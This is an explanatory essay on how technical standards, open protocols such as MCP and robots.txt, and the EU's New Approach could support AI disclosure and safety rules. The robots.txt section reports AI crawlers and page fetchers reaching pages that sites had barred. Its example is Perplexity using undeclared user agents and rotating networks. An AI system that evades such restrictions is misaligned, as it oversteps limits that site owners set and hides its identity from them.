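# Technical standards as a tool for AI disclosure and safety regulation

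## What technical standards are and how they gain legal force

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised process, that sets a format, a test, a procedure or a required level of performance. Standards define paper sizes and the rules browsers use to request pages from servers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000 standards, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons for AI from other industries.

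Governments now want AI developers to disclose what their systems are and to show that the systems are safe. These requirements mean little until someone specifies which facts developers must disclose and in what format, which tests they must run, and what results they must achieve. Legislators can write these details into the law, leave them to technical standards, or split them between the two. The choice matters because different bodies write laws and standards, and because a standard initially has no legal force.

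The current text of the EU's regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". World trade rules also treat standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory, according to a trade-law course from the Jean Monnet Program. Americans use the word "standard" more loosely. The US "federal standard" for child car seats, which the Ada Lovelace Institute discusses in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), is binding law. It is therefore a detailed mandate, meaning a law or regulation that itself states exactly what people must do or disclose, and how.

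### Four kinds of standard

Some standards, called interoperability standards, specify a format or protocol so that products made by different companies work together. For example, Blu-ray and HD DVD were rival formats for storing films on a disc. Either would have worked, as long as disc makers and player makers settled on the same one. In AI, an industry consortium called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a format for recording where an image or video came from.

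A test method specifies how to measure something, but not what score is good enough. To test a child car seat, engineers crash it with a dummy strapped in, and the US rules even specify the temperature for washing the dummy's clothes beforehand (71 to 82 °C). Such detail helps two laboratories get the same result for the same seat. An AI counterpart is ISO/IEC 5259-2, a set of measures for the quality of data used in machine learning. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) lists it among the core AI standards.

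A performance standard sets numerical targets. To earn the LEED label for green construction, for example, a building has to meet targets on matters from water use to carbon emissions. Few performance standards are specific to AI. The closest example is the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring that wasn't written for AI but can be applied to screening software. An employer divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result under 0.8 is a warning sign. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. Drafters of AI standards have mostly not set such thresholds. One European project reviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 offered only "example metrics" for trustworthiness. At a standards summit in 2026, OECD economist Luis Aranda complained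 that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good", as White reported in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*.

Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes and do not set performance levels for its products. For example, a bank that wants to show it looks after customers' data can follow ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. The AI equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that adopts it has to demonstrate that it can evaluate and reduce risks, keep good records of its data and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check all of this, but because they assess the organisation rather than its products, a company could pass the audit and still sell a bad model.

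A single document often combines more than one kind of standard. The car-seat rules, for example, contain both a test and a pass mark. A call for "AI safety standards" could mean any of the four kinds.

### Who writes them

The members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies. ISO starts a project when a simple majority of a committee's participating members approve it and at least five of them agree to supply experts. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the experts then write a draft in a working group, where they act as individuals rather than as national representatives. The committee has at least eight weeks to comment, and its chair judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.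 Consensus does not require unanimity, so opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft.

After that, every national body has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, another ballot with the same thresholds normally follows. Abstentions are not counted, and neither are negative votes without technical comments in the twelve-week ballot. So a country that objects to a draft for moral or political reasons has to express the objection in technical terms. This is easier for booster seats than for AI, where, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the "representativeness" of a dataset may be a mathematical property, a legal issue and a moral question at once.

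Europe has two standards organisations of its own, CEN and CENELEC, the second of which covers electrical matters. Their members are 43 national bodies from 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, and when either organisation adopts a European standard, each country has to adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Under the voting rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with 65% of the population of all those voting, while a CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes.

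The European Commission requests roughly 30% of these standards to support EU legislation. The organisations count the votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, which include the national bodies of EU countries. If the two results differ, the Blue-type result prevails, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. The EU required this change by law in 2022, which suggests that it takes the content of these nominally private documents seriously.

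The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, by contrast has no members and holds no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group by signing up to its mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when an employer is paying them. Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal to help the chair gauge opinion, but the hum alone doesn't decide the matter. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explained that the chair has to decide whether the group has properly considered and answered each technical objection. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may therefore fall short of "rough consensus" if the five have a good objection that nobody has answered. Resnick acknowledged, however, that practice had been drifting towards ordinary voting. The IETF also values "running code", meaning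 software that already works, over designs on paper.

Government laboratories and industry consortia also write standards and similar guidance. After several rounds of open calls for input, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to the internal processes of organisations that use AI. White reported that American companies rely on it heavily because they have no general federal AI law to follow. Consortia such as C2PA are groups of companies that share a technical problem.

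Industry has the most influence in most of these standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes this to membership fees, drafts that outsiders usually cannot see, finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read, and the fact that most people with the right expertise already work for companies. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* requires the European standards organisations to encourage consumer, environmental and workers' groups to take part, but does not give those groups a right to vote.

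### Disclosure rules and safety rules

A disclosure rule requires a company to report facts, while a safety rule requires it to achieve a particular result. Food law, for example, requires a soup maker to print the salt content on the tin (disclosure) and to keep harmful bacteria out of the soup (safety). A very salty soup can still comply with the labelling rule, because that rule doesn't limit the amount of salt.

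Suppose a law requires AI developers to test whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and to publish the results. This is a disclosure rule, and a developer can comply with it by publishing an alarming result. If the law also forbids the release of any model above a certain score, it contains a safety rule as well. Disclosure alone may still change behaviour, since customers, insurers and journalists can react to the results, but the pressure then comes from them rather than from the law.

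Disclosure rules and safety rules need different standards. Disclosure depends mostly on formats and test methods, because nobody can compare developers that run different tests and report the results in different formats. Safety rules also need a performance level. Where nobody can agree on one, the usual fallback is a management system standard, which assumes that a careful organisation will make a safe product. Standards could therefore be ready for disclosure well before they are ready for safety.

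### From voluntary to binding

Markets can make a standard compulsory in practice even when no law requires it. After Blu-ray beat HD DVD in the market, companies could still legally make HD DVD players but would have struggled to sell them.

A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, and when the buyer is a government, this can affect a whole industry. EU procurement rules already direct public authorities to describe what they want by reference to recognised standards "or equivalent". The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, would like governments everywhere to do this instead of inventing their own requirements. A management-system standard suits the purpose well because the buyer can ask for the auditor's certificate.

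Standards can also gain legal force through the courts. A judge deciding whether a company behaved reasonably may look to the relevant standard, so following it gives the company partial protection if something goes wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to medical malpractice trials, where expert witnesses add context that no written standard contains.

Legislators can go further and name a standard in law as one accepted way to comply. The EU does this through harmonised standards, which are European standards drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may instead use another method and prove for itself that the method meets the law, so CEN-CENELEC stress that the use of standards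 remains voluntary. This is formally correct, but the standards are hard to call optional in practice because, according to White, some European organisations argue that they cannot effectively comply with the EU's AI Act until the promised standards arrive.

The last step is compulsory reference, where the law requires everyone to follow the named standard. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration often cites standards from the American National Standards Institute, a private body, in its rules. Employers must follow the edition named in the rule, so a newer edition becomes binding only when the agency updates the rule, which it often does.

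### One duty, written three ways

Companies in the EU have had to label certain AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). How might a legislature write the simplest such duty, to reveal that an image is AI-generated?

A detailed mandate could require anyone who publishes such an image to print "AI-generated" in the lower left corner, in letters at least a twentieth of the image's height. Publishers would know what to do, and an inspector could check the label with a ruler. But the rule doesn't cover what happens when someone crops the corner off, whether a photograph counts if software only removed a lamp post from it, or how a search engine should read the label. Legislators can add clauses only for the gaps they think of. A company that follows the rule exactly has also met its obligation whether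 or not viewers notice the label.

A law that combines a legal goal with a standard would require companies to make sure that people and software can recognise an AI-generated image, and would accept following a named standard as one way to do it. Whoever writes the standard would have to settle the hard questions of how much cropping and compression a mark must survive and how many false alarms are tolerable. The legislature would also leave open what companies should do before the standard exists and whether some other method is good enough, and a regulator or a court would have to judge these case by case.

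The EU's actual arrangement is close to this version, but with a voluntary code of practice, drafted outside CEN and CENELEC, in place of the standard. The European Commission announced the final code in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), less than two months before the August date. The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting, with participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states, as the law firm Reed Smith describes in *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. One part of the code covers how providers of AI systems should mark content and make it detectable, a duty that an amending law postponed to 2 December 2026. The other covers how those who use the systems should label deepfakes and certain texts. The law firm Jones Day expected the code to become an important reference point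 for proving compliance, even though it is voluntary, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026).

A standard alone would be a published format, such as C2PA's, that any camera maker, AI developer or website could adopt but none would have to. It could specify in great technical detail how to write and read a mark showing an image's origin, but nobody would face a penalty for leaving the mark out. The people with most reason to hide an image's origin are the least likely to add a mark voluntarily, so a viewer who finds none learns very little.

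Supporters of open protocols want developers to disclose their systems' properties, test results and limits in shared, machine-readable formats, and expect these formats to spread with little detailed law. Supporters of dividing the work between legislators and standards bodies want legislators to set binding goals and standards bodies to choose the methods. Supporters of detailed mandates want the specifics written into binding law, so that public authorities decide what is sufficient and no developer can opt out.

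## The case for disclosure through open protocols

Tim O'Reilly, who publishes books on computing, and the economist Ilan Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in early 2024 to work out what regulators need to know about AI products. They have come to think that the most useful disclosures are those programs make to each other as they work. On this view, developers should build disclosure into open protocols, start with very little, and add to it as people find out what they need.

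In an essay for the AI Disclosures Project (2025), O'Reilly uses the example of clicking on a link. The browser looks up the site's name in a shared directory, the Domain Name System, and gets back a numerical address. It sends a request to that address, with details such as what kind of program it is and which languages and file types it accepts. The server replies with a status code and the page. Because both sides disclose this information in a fixed format, they can work together without anyone asking permission first, even if the server's owner has never heard of the browser's maker.

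Most disclosure bills take a very different approach. By July 2024, legislators in 15 US states had considered at least 40 measures on AI disclosures or disclaimers during that two-year session. O'Reilly objected that most such proposals only require a warning, such as a notice that the user is talking to a machine. He compared them to ingredient lists on food, which are sometimes useful but not very detailed.

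*Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy* (AI Disclosures Project, March 2026) calls the web's kind of disclosure "functional". Its practical advantage is that somebody uses it. Nobody may ever notice a mistake on page 90 of a developer's safety report, but a browser that misreports which file types it accepts will get pages it can't display, and its users will complain the same day. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) goes further, claiming that protocols can make compliance automatic and enforcement continuous, and can adapt far faster than legislation.

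Protocols also give regulators points where they can monitor activity. Banks check for fraud as payments cross their networks, and email providers filter spam as it passes through their servers. O'Reilly thinks regulators should find the equivalent points in AI and concentrate on those.

### The internet, accounting and the road

The advice to start small comes from Gall's law, a maxim that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked. O'Reilly's main example is a contest between two network designs that he watched early in his career. European telephone monopolies and most governments backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which divided communication into seven layers and was rigorous from the beginning. Meanwhile, a loose community of researchers built the internet on a few simple protocols, and its standards body, the IETF, expected running code that worked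 with other people's software. The internet won, and OSI survives mainly as a way to teach networking theory.

This is good evidence that a committee can specify too much too early, but weaker evidence that governments should stay out, because public money supported the simple system. O'Reilly himself recalls that Network Solutions ran the original registry of top-level domain names under a contract from the US National Science Foundation.

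Starting with a minimal protocol also has a drawback. O'Reilly accepts that protocols become nearly impossible to replace once people depend on them, and gives the example of SMTP, the email protocol from 1982. SMTP's original design had no way to verify a message's sender, and email providers have been fighting forged mail ever since. If the designers of an AI protocol leave something out of the first version, it may stay missing for decades, or be added only in an awkward form.

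Accounting is the closest precedent because it concerns what companies reveal about themselves. O'Reilly (2025) recounts in *One Year Later* that the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" after the stock market crash of 1929, when many companies had misrepresented their finances. The accountants standardised methods that businesses had already developed over centuries to understand and control their own money. O'Reilly concludes that AI disclosure should likewise begin with the measurements that AI companies already make for their own use.

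He has also written that accounting standards "evolved rather than being imposed". That is mostly true of their content, but they became universal through legislation. By 1929, businesses had kept accounts for centuries, but investors still couldn't rely on what companies published. Congress then passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required companies that sold stock to the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and report their finances truthfully, regularly and in a standard format.

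The two laws left the details to accountants, who refined them through a series of organisations until the private Financial Accounting Standards Board took over the job in 1973, with the SEC's approval. After the law had made such accounts normal, banks and private investors came to demand them from the companies they dealt with, so the standards spread well beyond the companies the law covered. The precedent therefore supports having private experts write the details of a compulsory duty, but it doesn't show that companies would have adopted the standards without one.

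The history of road rules is similar. Speed limits, traffic lights and driving licences appeared soon after the car, but they weren't universal in the US until at least the 1940s. O'Reilly describes many shared rules as Nash equilibria, which are stable because nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. That is true of which side of the road to drive on, since a driver who ignores the local custom will probably crash. Speed limits aren't equilibria in this sense, because a driver who speeds usually arrives sooner, so they need police to enforce them. Even road signs, the most obvious disclosures on the road, needed legal backing. American towns could use unmarked speed limits to collect fines from unsuspecting drivers until laws in the 1940s made them post a sign wherever the limit changed.

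### Who ends up owning the market

O'Reilly and Strauss care about protocols largely because of their effect on competition. O'Reilly contrasts railways, which have central control, fixed stations and a charge for every trip, with roads, which anyone can join by laying a driveway and which carry buses and motorcycles alike. He fears that companies selling metered access to their own AI models are building the equivalent of a railway, and he would prefer many models and services connected through shared protocols.

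Open protocols are appealing partly because they reduce the work of connecting AI applications to outside services. Without a shared protocol, every application needs a separate connector for every service, so *M* applications and *N* services need *M* × *N* connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of *M* + *N* implementations. For 20 applications and 500 services, that is 520 implementations instead of 10,000 connectors. The reduction matters most to a small company that could never have written 500 connectors. A shared protocol also makes it easier for users to change models, because the new model can reach the same services.

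Moure and colleagues don't claim that this is enough to keep a market competitive. The web and email run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. Services also have to opt in, and their owners can change their minds. The workplace chat service Slack, for example, has tightened outside access to its data. Anthropic, the AI company that invented the protocol Moure and colleagues most admire, temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to its models when rival OpenAI was set to buy the application.

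They therefore want governments to make the largest platforms open users' data to authorised applications, with the users' consent. They cite banking as a precedent. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to account data and payment functions. American banks and financial technology companies instead created a voluntary standard called FDX. It is widely used, with 114 million customer connections, but unlike the EU law, it does not require banks to take part and only lets applications read data, not start payments.

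O'Reilly and Strauss's worry about market power also explains why they want companies to disclose operating metrics, the numbers managers use to steer a product, such as how long people spend on it. They argue that Google and Amazon first succeeded by showing people the best results and later promoted paid ones. Outsiders could see the change in the companies' finances but not in the internal metrics that drove it. O'Reilly and Strauss want to record what AI companies optimise for while the companies still compete to serve users well.

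AI developers currently treat persuasiveness, for example, as a risk to limit, but a developer whose chatbot depended on advertising would have a reason to increase it. Measuring it every quarter might reveal that change, which a single test before release would miss. O'Reilly also criticizes developers for treating the sources of their training data as trade secrets and for hiding their rules on training with users' conversations in terms of service that keep changing. He would let developers disclose some of this information in confidence to trusted intermediaries instead of making it all public.

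The AI Disclosures Project's *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* calls for measures of "fairness, safety, and alignment with user interests" but doesn't specify how to calculate them. O'Reilly wrote in 2025 that it was too early to standardise the reporting of operating metrics, and the project admitted that year that it "didn't get very far initially" in finding a common language.

Regulators could use the logs and telemetry (automatic measurements of running software) that technology companies already use to monitor their systems, so companies wouldn't have to collect everything from scratch. But a company's internal dashboard isn't part of any exchange with another program, so nothing stops working if the company keeps it private.

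### The Model Context Protocol

The project's main example from AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in late 2024. It connects an AI application, called the client, to outside services such as calendars and databases. The client reaches each service through a program called a server, which takes requests in the protocol's format.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to search a library's catalogue for books about otters. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the protocol's current version, describes the steps that follow. The client may first check what the server supports. It requests a list of the server's tools, which gives the inputs each tool takes and how long the list will stay valid. The model picks the search tool. The client then sends a single request containing the protocol version, the tool's name, the word "otters", the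 client's name and version number, and the optional protocol features the client supports. The server runs the search and returns the results.

Sometimes a server needs a decision from the user, for example before it deletes three files. It then returns a question instead of a result, and the client shows the user the question and resends the original request with the answer attached. According to the project's preview of the same release, Model Context Protocol (2026), servers may ask such questions only while handling a request, so every prompt the user sees is tied to a request.

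Earlier versions opened with a handshake and a session number, which tied the client to one machine. Both made large services hard to run, so the maintainers removed them in July 2026. They also moved a feature for long-running tasks out of the core after real use exposed flaws in its design. O'Reilly recommends this kind of evolution, although these changes forced some developers to rewrite working software.

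Use of MCP has grown very quickly. The two main software kits for building MCP clients and servers had about 2 million downloads a month at launch and about 97 million by March 2026, according to Doolpa's *Model Context Protocol Hits 97 Million Monthly Downloads (March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of all the official kits had passed 400 million by July. Downloads exaggerate use, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but there are other signs that people rely on the protocol. Anthropic lists over 950 MCP servers in its directory and says millions of people use them every day. At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, AI agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries.

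Anthropic no longer owns MCP, having donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Core maintainers help decide which proposals enter each release, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) promises two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Anyone can join a working group and suggest a change, but national bodies don't vote on the result as they do at ISO. A proposal for the core standard can't become final until the project has a matching test, which is a stricter version of the IETF's preference for running code.

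But MCP discloses very little about AI. In MCP, a client's "capabilities" are the protocol features it supports, such as the ability to ask the user a question, not what the model can do. The fields in the otter request don't include the model's training data, its scores on tests for dangerous abilities, what its developer did about those scores, or the operating metrics that O'Reilly and Strauss want.

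Even the client's name is optional. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) states that clients "SHOULD" identify themselves, which in technical standards means a strong recommendation. Finding out which person an agent works for is harder still. *The internet of agents will make or break democracy* names identity as one of the main missing pieces, and criticizes agents' current reliance on passwords stored in plain text files.

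O'Reilly and Strauss know about these gaps. In their introduction to an essay by Rodriguez (2026), they listed agent identity and attestation (a way to prove a claim about a system) among the things that should be open standards first and competing products second. Safety information is harder to add, because neither end of the connection needs it. The library's server can find books about otters whether or not the model behind the request could also help someone make a pathogen. The people who would need to know that, such as regulators and the public, aren't part of the exchange.

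### What a protocol can enforce by itself

MCP requires each request sent over the web to include the tool's name in both the body and a header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest. If the two names differ, the server rejects the request, so a developer who gets the format wrong finds out at once, without an inspector. This is what Moure and colleagues mean when they call compliance automatic.

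But such a check covers only the form of a message. A client can give a false name in the correct format, and the server will accept it. The web has the same problem with the user-agent string, in which a browser or bot names itself. O'Reilly himself gives this string as an example of a functional disclosure. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented how Perplexity, an AI search company, fetched pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity used undeclared user agents and a rotating set of source networks (*terms.txt*, 2026).

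Protocols can enforce honesty when the sender needs the receiver to have the right information, as with a delivery address. A browser that misstates which file types it accepts gets a broken page, but a bot that gives a false name still gets the page it wanted. Most safety disclosures are like the bot's name, because a developer whose model did badly on a test for dangerous abilities gains nothing from reporting the score accurately unless someone else penalizes false reports.

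### robots.txt

Some protocols don't even enforce their format this way; they only let one side state a wish. The best known is the Robots Exclusion Protocol. A website owner publishes a text file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and the parts of the site each should avoid. A newspaper that doesn't want OpenAI to train models on its articles can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallow the whole site. A crawler that follows the protocol will then stay away, but any other crawler can still request the articles, and the newspaper's server will send them unless it blocks that crawler separately. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt and several later files of the same type as "declarations with nothing behind them".

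Website owners have still used the file heavily. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than a quarter among the most actively maintained sites in common training datasets.

The best-known training crawlers seem to have mostly followed robots.txt instructions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites earlier research which found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, complied. But *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because of spoofing, in which one bot uses another's name. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), researchers have also tested bots with controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varies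 by type of bot.

The results are worse for page fetchers, which load a page in response to a chatbot user's question. Most of the figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access and so benefits when publishers worry about them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier figure of 3.3%. Digiday, citing TollBit's data, reported that 30% of AI bot scrapes bypassed it by the fourth quarter.

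For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers had reached forbidden pages on European sites. The earlier figures measure the share of all AI bot traffic that broke the rules, whereas this one covers one kind of bot in one region, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the problem halved. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for OpenAI's chatbot, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator promised to obey the rules.

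OpenAI's documentation says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, and Google says that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But nobody has the authority to decide whether a tool like ChatGPT-User is more like a browser or a crawler, so each company decides for itself and can change its answer at any time. OpenAI used to state in its documentation that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt, but it deleted that wording in December 2025.

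Some websites now block AI bots rather than rely on the bots' operators to follow robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. Cloudflare serves more than 20% of all web domains, so AI companies have reason to stay on good terms with it. But this gives one company a great deal of power, which O'Reilly and Strauss hoped open protocols would prevent.

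The IETF has been trying to write a standard more precise than robots.txt. In January 2025 it set up a working group on AI preferences, so that a website could, for example, allow search engines but refuse AI training. The group was supposed to finish by September. Its last call for comments that month got a response the group hadn't anticipated, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), and the group failed to reach consensus.

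Notes from a later meeting of the IETF group described the group as "back to square one", and its chairs cut the more contentious terms to get a workable minimum. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August 2026, still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. Even if the group succeeds, its charter doesn't cover enforcement, so AI companies will be able to ignore the new signals as they can the old ones.

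This complicates O'Reilly's account of the early internet, because the same organisation has stalled while using much the same methods. One likely reason is that running code can't settle the dispute. Engineers can test whether two programs exchange data correctly, but not whether an AI-written answer with links at the bottom counts as "search". Publishers and AI companies have a financial stake in that definition.

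### What O'Reilly and Strauss reply

O'Reilly blames bad incentives for the fight over scraping. He draws on mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce good results for everyone. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, argued that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. O'Reilly's favourite example is YouTube's Content ID. Music publishers wanted YouTube to take down videos that used their songs without permission, but YouTube offered instead to identify the songs and share the advertising money with the publishers. He would like AI companies and writers to reach a similar bargain.

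A bargain like that would give both sides a reason to make accurate disclosures, which robots.txt doesn't. But Content ID had advantages that an open protocol lacks. One company controlled the platform and could scan every upload, and the publishers could cite copyright law when they demanded removal. Writers whose work is spread across thousands of separate websites have no such platform, and they are still fighting in court over what rights copyright law gives them.

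He isn't worried about whether MCP survives or is replaced because, he argues, it has already turned a race for a single dominant AI platform into a market with room for many winners. That addresses doubts about whether one protocol will last, but it doesn't help with safety.

On safety, the project argues that regulators should watch how companies deploy AI and what they optimise it for. It compares regulators who look only at models to car inspectors who visit the factory and ignore the roads. This is a fair criticism of rules that stop at release, and some harms, such as fraud by AI agents, may well be easiest to spot while the agents are in use. But factory inspections exist because it is better to find faulty brakes before anyone drives the car, and the authorities will likewise want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon before it is on the market.

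O'Reilly and Strauss still see a role for law. Besides compulsory access to data, O'Reilly has called since 2023 for mandatory disclosure of the methods that AI companies already use to measure and control their systems. He also wants a register of AI systems that regulators can build on once they know what needs regulating. These proposals are in tension with his later insistence that people should stop seeing disclosure as "a mandate from regulators". The positions are compatible if the law requires companies to disclose and leaves the format to a protocol, much as the securities laws left the details to accountants. Cloud providers could then be required, for instance, to reject any model without a risk manifest, a machine-readable file of the model's properties, test results and limits. A developer who left out the safety information would find out as quickly as one who sends a malformed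 request does today.

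## The case for goals in law and methods in standards

A law that requires companies to disclose information but leaves the format to a protocol is one version of a broader approach. Legislators settle the political question of what a product must achieve, and standards bodies settle the mostly technical question of how its maker can show that it does. The EU has regulated many ordinary products this way for about forty years and has now extended the approach to AI.

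### The New Approach

Early European product laws were very detailed. According to the European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), officials usually wrote them this way because they didn't trust companies to be rigorous about health and safety. Until 1986 every member state also had to agree to such laws, so one government could hold up a directive over a detail.

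In a 1979 case about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, the European Court of Justice ruled that a country could keep out goods from another member state only if they failed "essential requirements". The ruling suggested that European law did not need to include minor rules, since breaking one could never justify a ban.

Governments acted on this in the Council's resolution of 7 May 1985, which set out what became known as the New Approach. Under it, the law sets only the essential requirements, and standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write the technical specifications. Products that follow these voluntary standards get the presumption of conformity that the AI Act still uses. A manufacturer whose design departs from them normally needs a certificate or test results from an independent body.

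The Council also planned for standards that proved inadequate. A country that finds a dangerous product can take it off the market even if the maker followed the standard exactly, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's legal effect. The Council wanted the legal requirements to be precise enough for certifiers to apply directly "in the absence of standards".

The method greatly reduced the number of laws needed. The Commission counts some 27 directives that used elements of the New Approach, against about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, although each of the 27 covered a much wider range of goods. The technical detail went into standards instead. In 2000 there were 1,004 requested standards for the law on construction products and 19 for the law on lifts, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards*.

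Toys and machinery suit this division of labour because most of their hazards are physical and familiar. A law can require that toys for toddlers have no parts small enough to choke on. A standard can then describe a cylinder roughly the size of a toddler's throat, and any part that fits inside it fails. For a machine, the law can require that workers' hands stay clear of the blade, and the standard can say how far away the guard must be. A legislator with no knowledge of engineering can see that these tests serve the law's goals. Most toys and machines also stay much the same after sale, and their makers had decades of accidents to learn from.

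The Council knew that the approach might not suit other products as well, and listed conditions for using it. It must be possible to separate the essential requirements from the manufacturing specifications, the field must be suitable for standards, and the products must be similar enough to share requirements. The Council saw little sense in the approach if legislators would have to write many specifications into the law to protect the public. It recommended starting with areas such as engineering products and building materials, and left the detailed rules for motor vehicles alone because they were already well advanced.

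There is good evidence that the New Approach helped trade, which was its main purpose. The British minister at the meeting told Parliament that it should bring "more rapid removal of barriers to trade" (Hansard, 1985), and the Commission likewise judges its success by the free movement of goods. This evidence doesn't show whether products were safer than they would have been under detailed laws. Under the first New Approach laws, requirements and standards also weren't enough to make countries trust each other's products, so the EU added common procedures for testing and certification in 1989 and 1990.

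### Does AI meet the conditions?

The AI Act applies the same model to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but its requirements are much harder to apply directly than a rule about choking. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and no certifier could test a screening tool against that word alone. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reviewed the standards then in preparation and found that those on accuracy focus on how a provider should select and validate its own metrics. Much of the decision about what level is appropriate, which Parliament left to a standards committee, therefore falls to the provider.

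*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) predicted that the real rule-making would arguably happen in the standards, because essential requirements are often unsuitable for direct application. Standards bodies are reluctant to take on that role. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), their guidelines keep questions of legal compliance out of standards to avoid creating trade barriers, which in practice confines ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that contain no requirements. Nobody could end up responsible for deciding, for example, how many qualified applicants a screening tool may wrongly reject.

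*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that mature, shared methods for AI are still emerging, but argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can already give assessors stable evidence. That seems right for some requirements, such as keeping logs, but is less convincing where people disagree about what the evidence should show.

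### Standards between companies

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar division of labour from a commercial starting point in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026). Yoo observes that a single company rarely builds a whole AI system. A hospital's triage tool might come from a software firm that adapted a model from a large developer, which got its data from several suppliers. The software firm needs to know what the developer tested, and the hospital needs to know what both did.

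Yoo thinks standards make this possible by settling which company handles which function, what information passes between them, and how each will behave in a given situation. He says the only alternative is for one company to supply everything, which is too strong, since companies can also negotiate contracts with each supplier. But contracts become expensive as the number of companies grows, and small buyers may not get the information they ask for.

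Yoo wants an AI standard to cover performance requirements, data, validation methods, protection against attacks, and acceptable risk. His model for the performance requirements is a safety standard for automated driving from the IEEE, an engineers' association. It covers seven common road scenarios and lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. He expects each industry to need its own standards, perhaps with a shared core, because he finds it hard to imagine one rule that suits both self-driving cars and bank loans.

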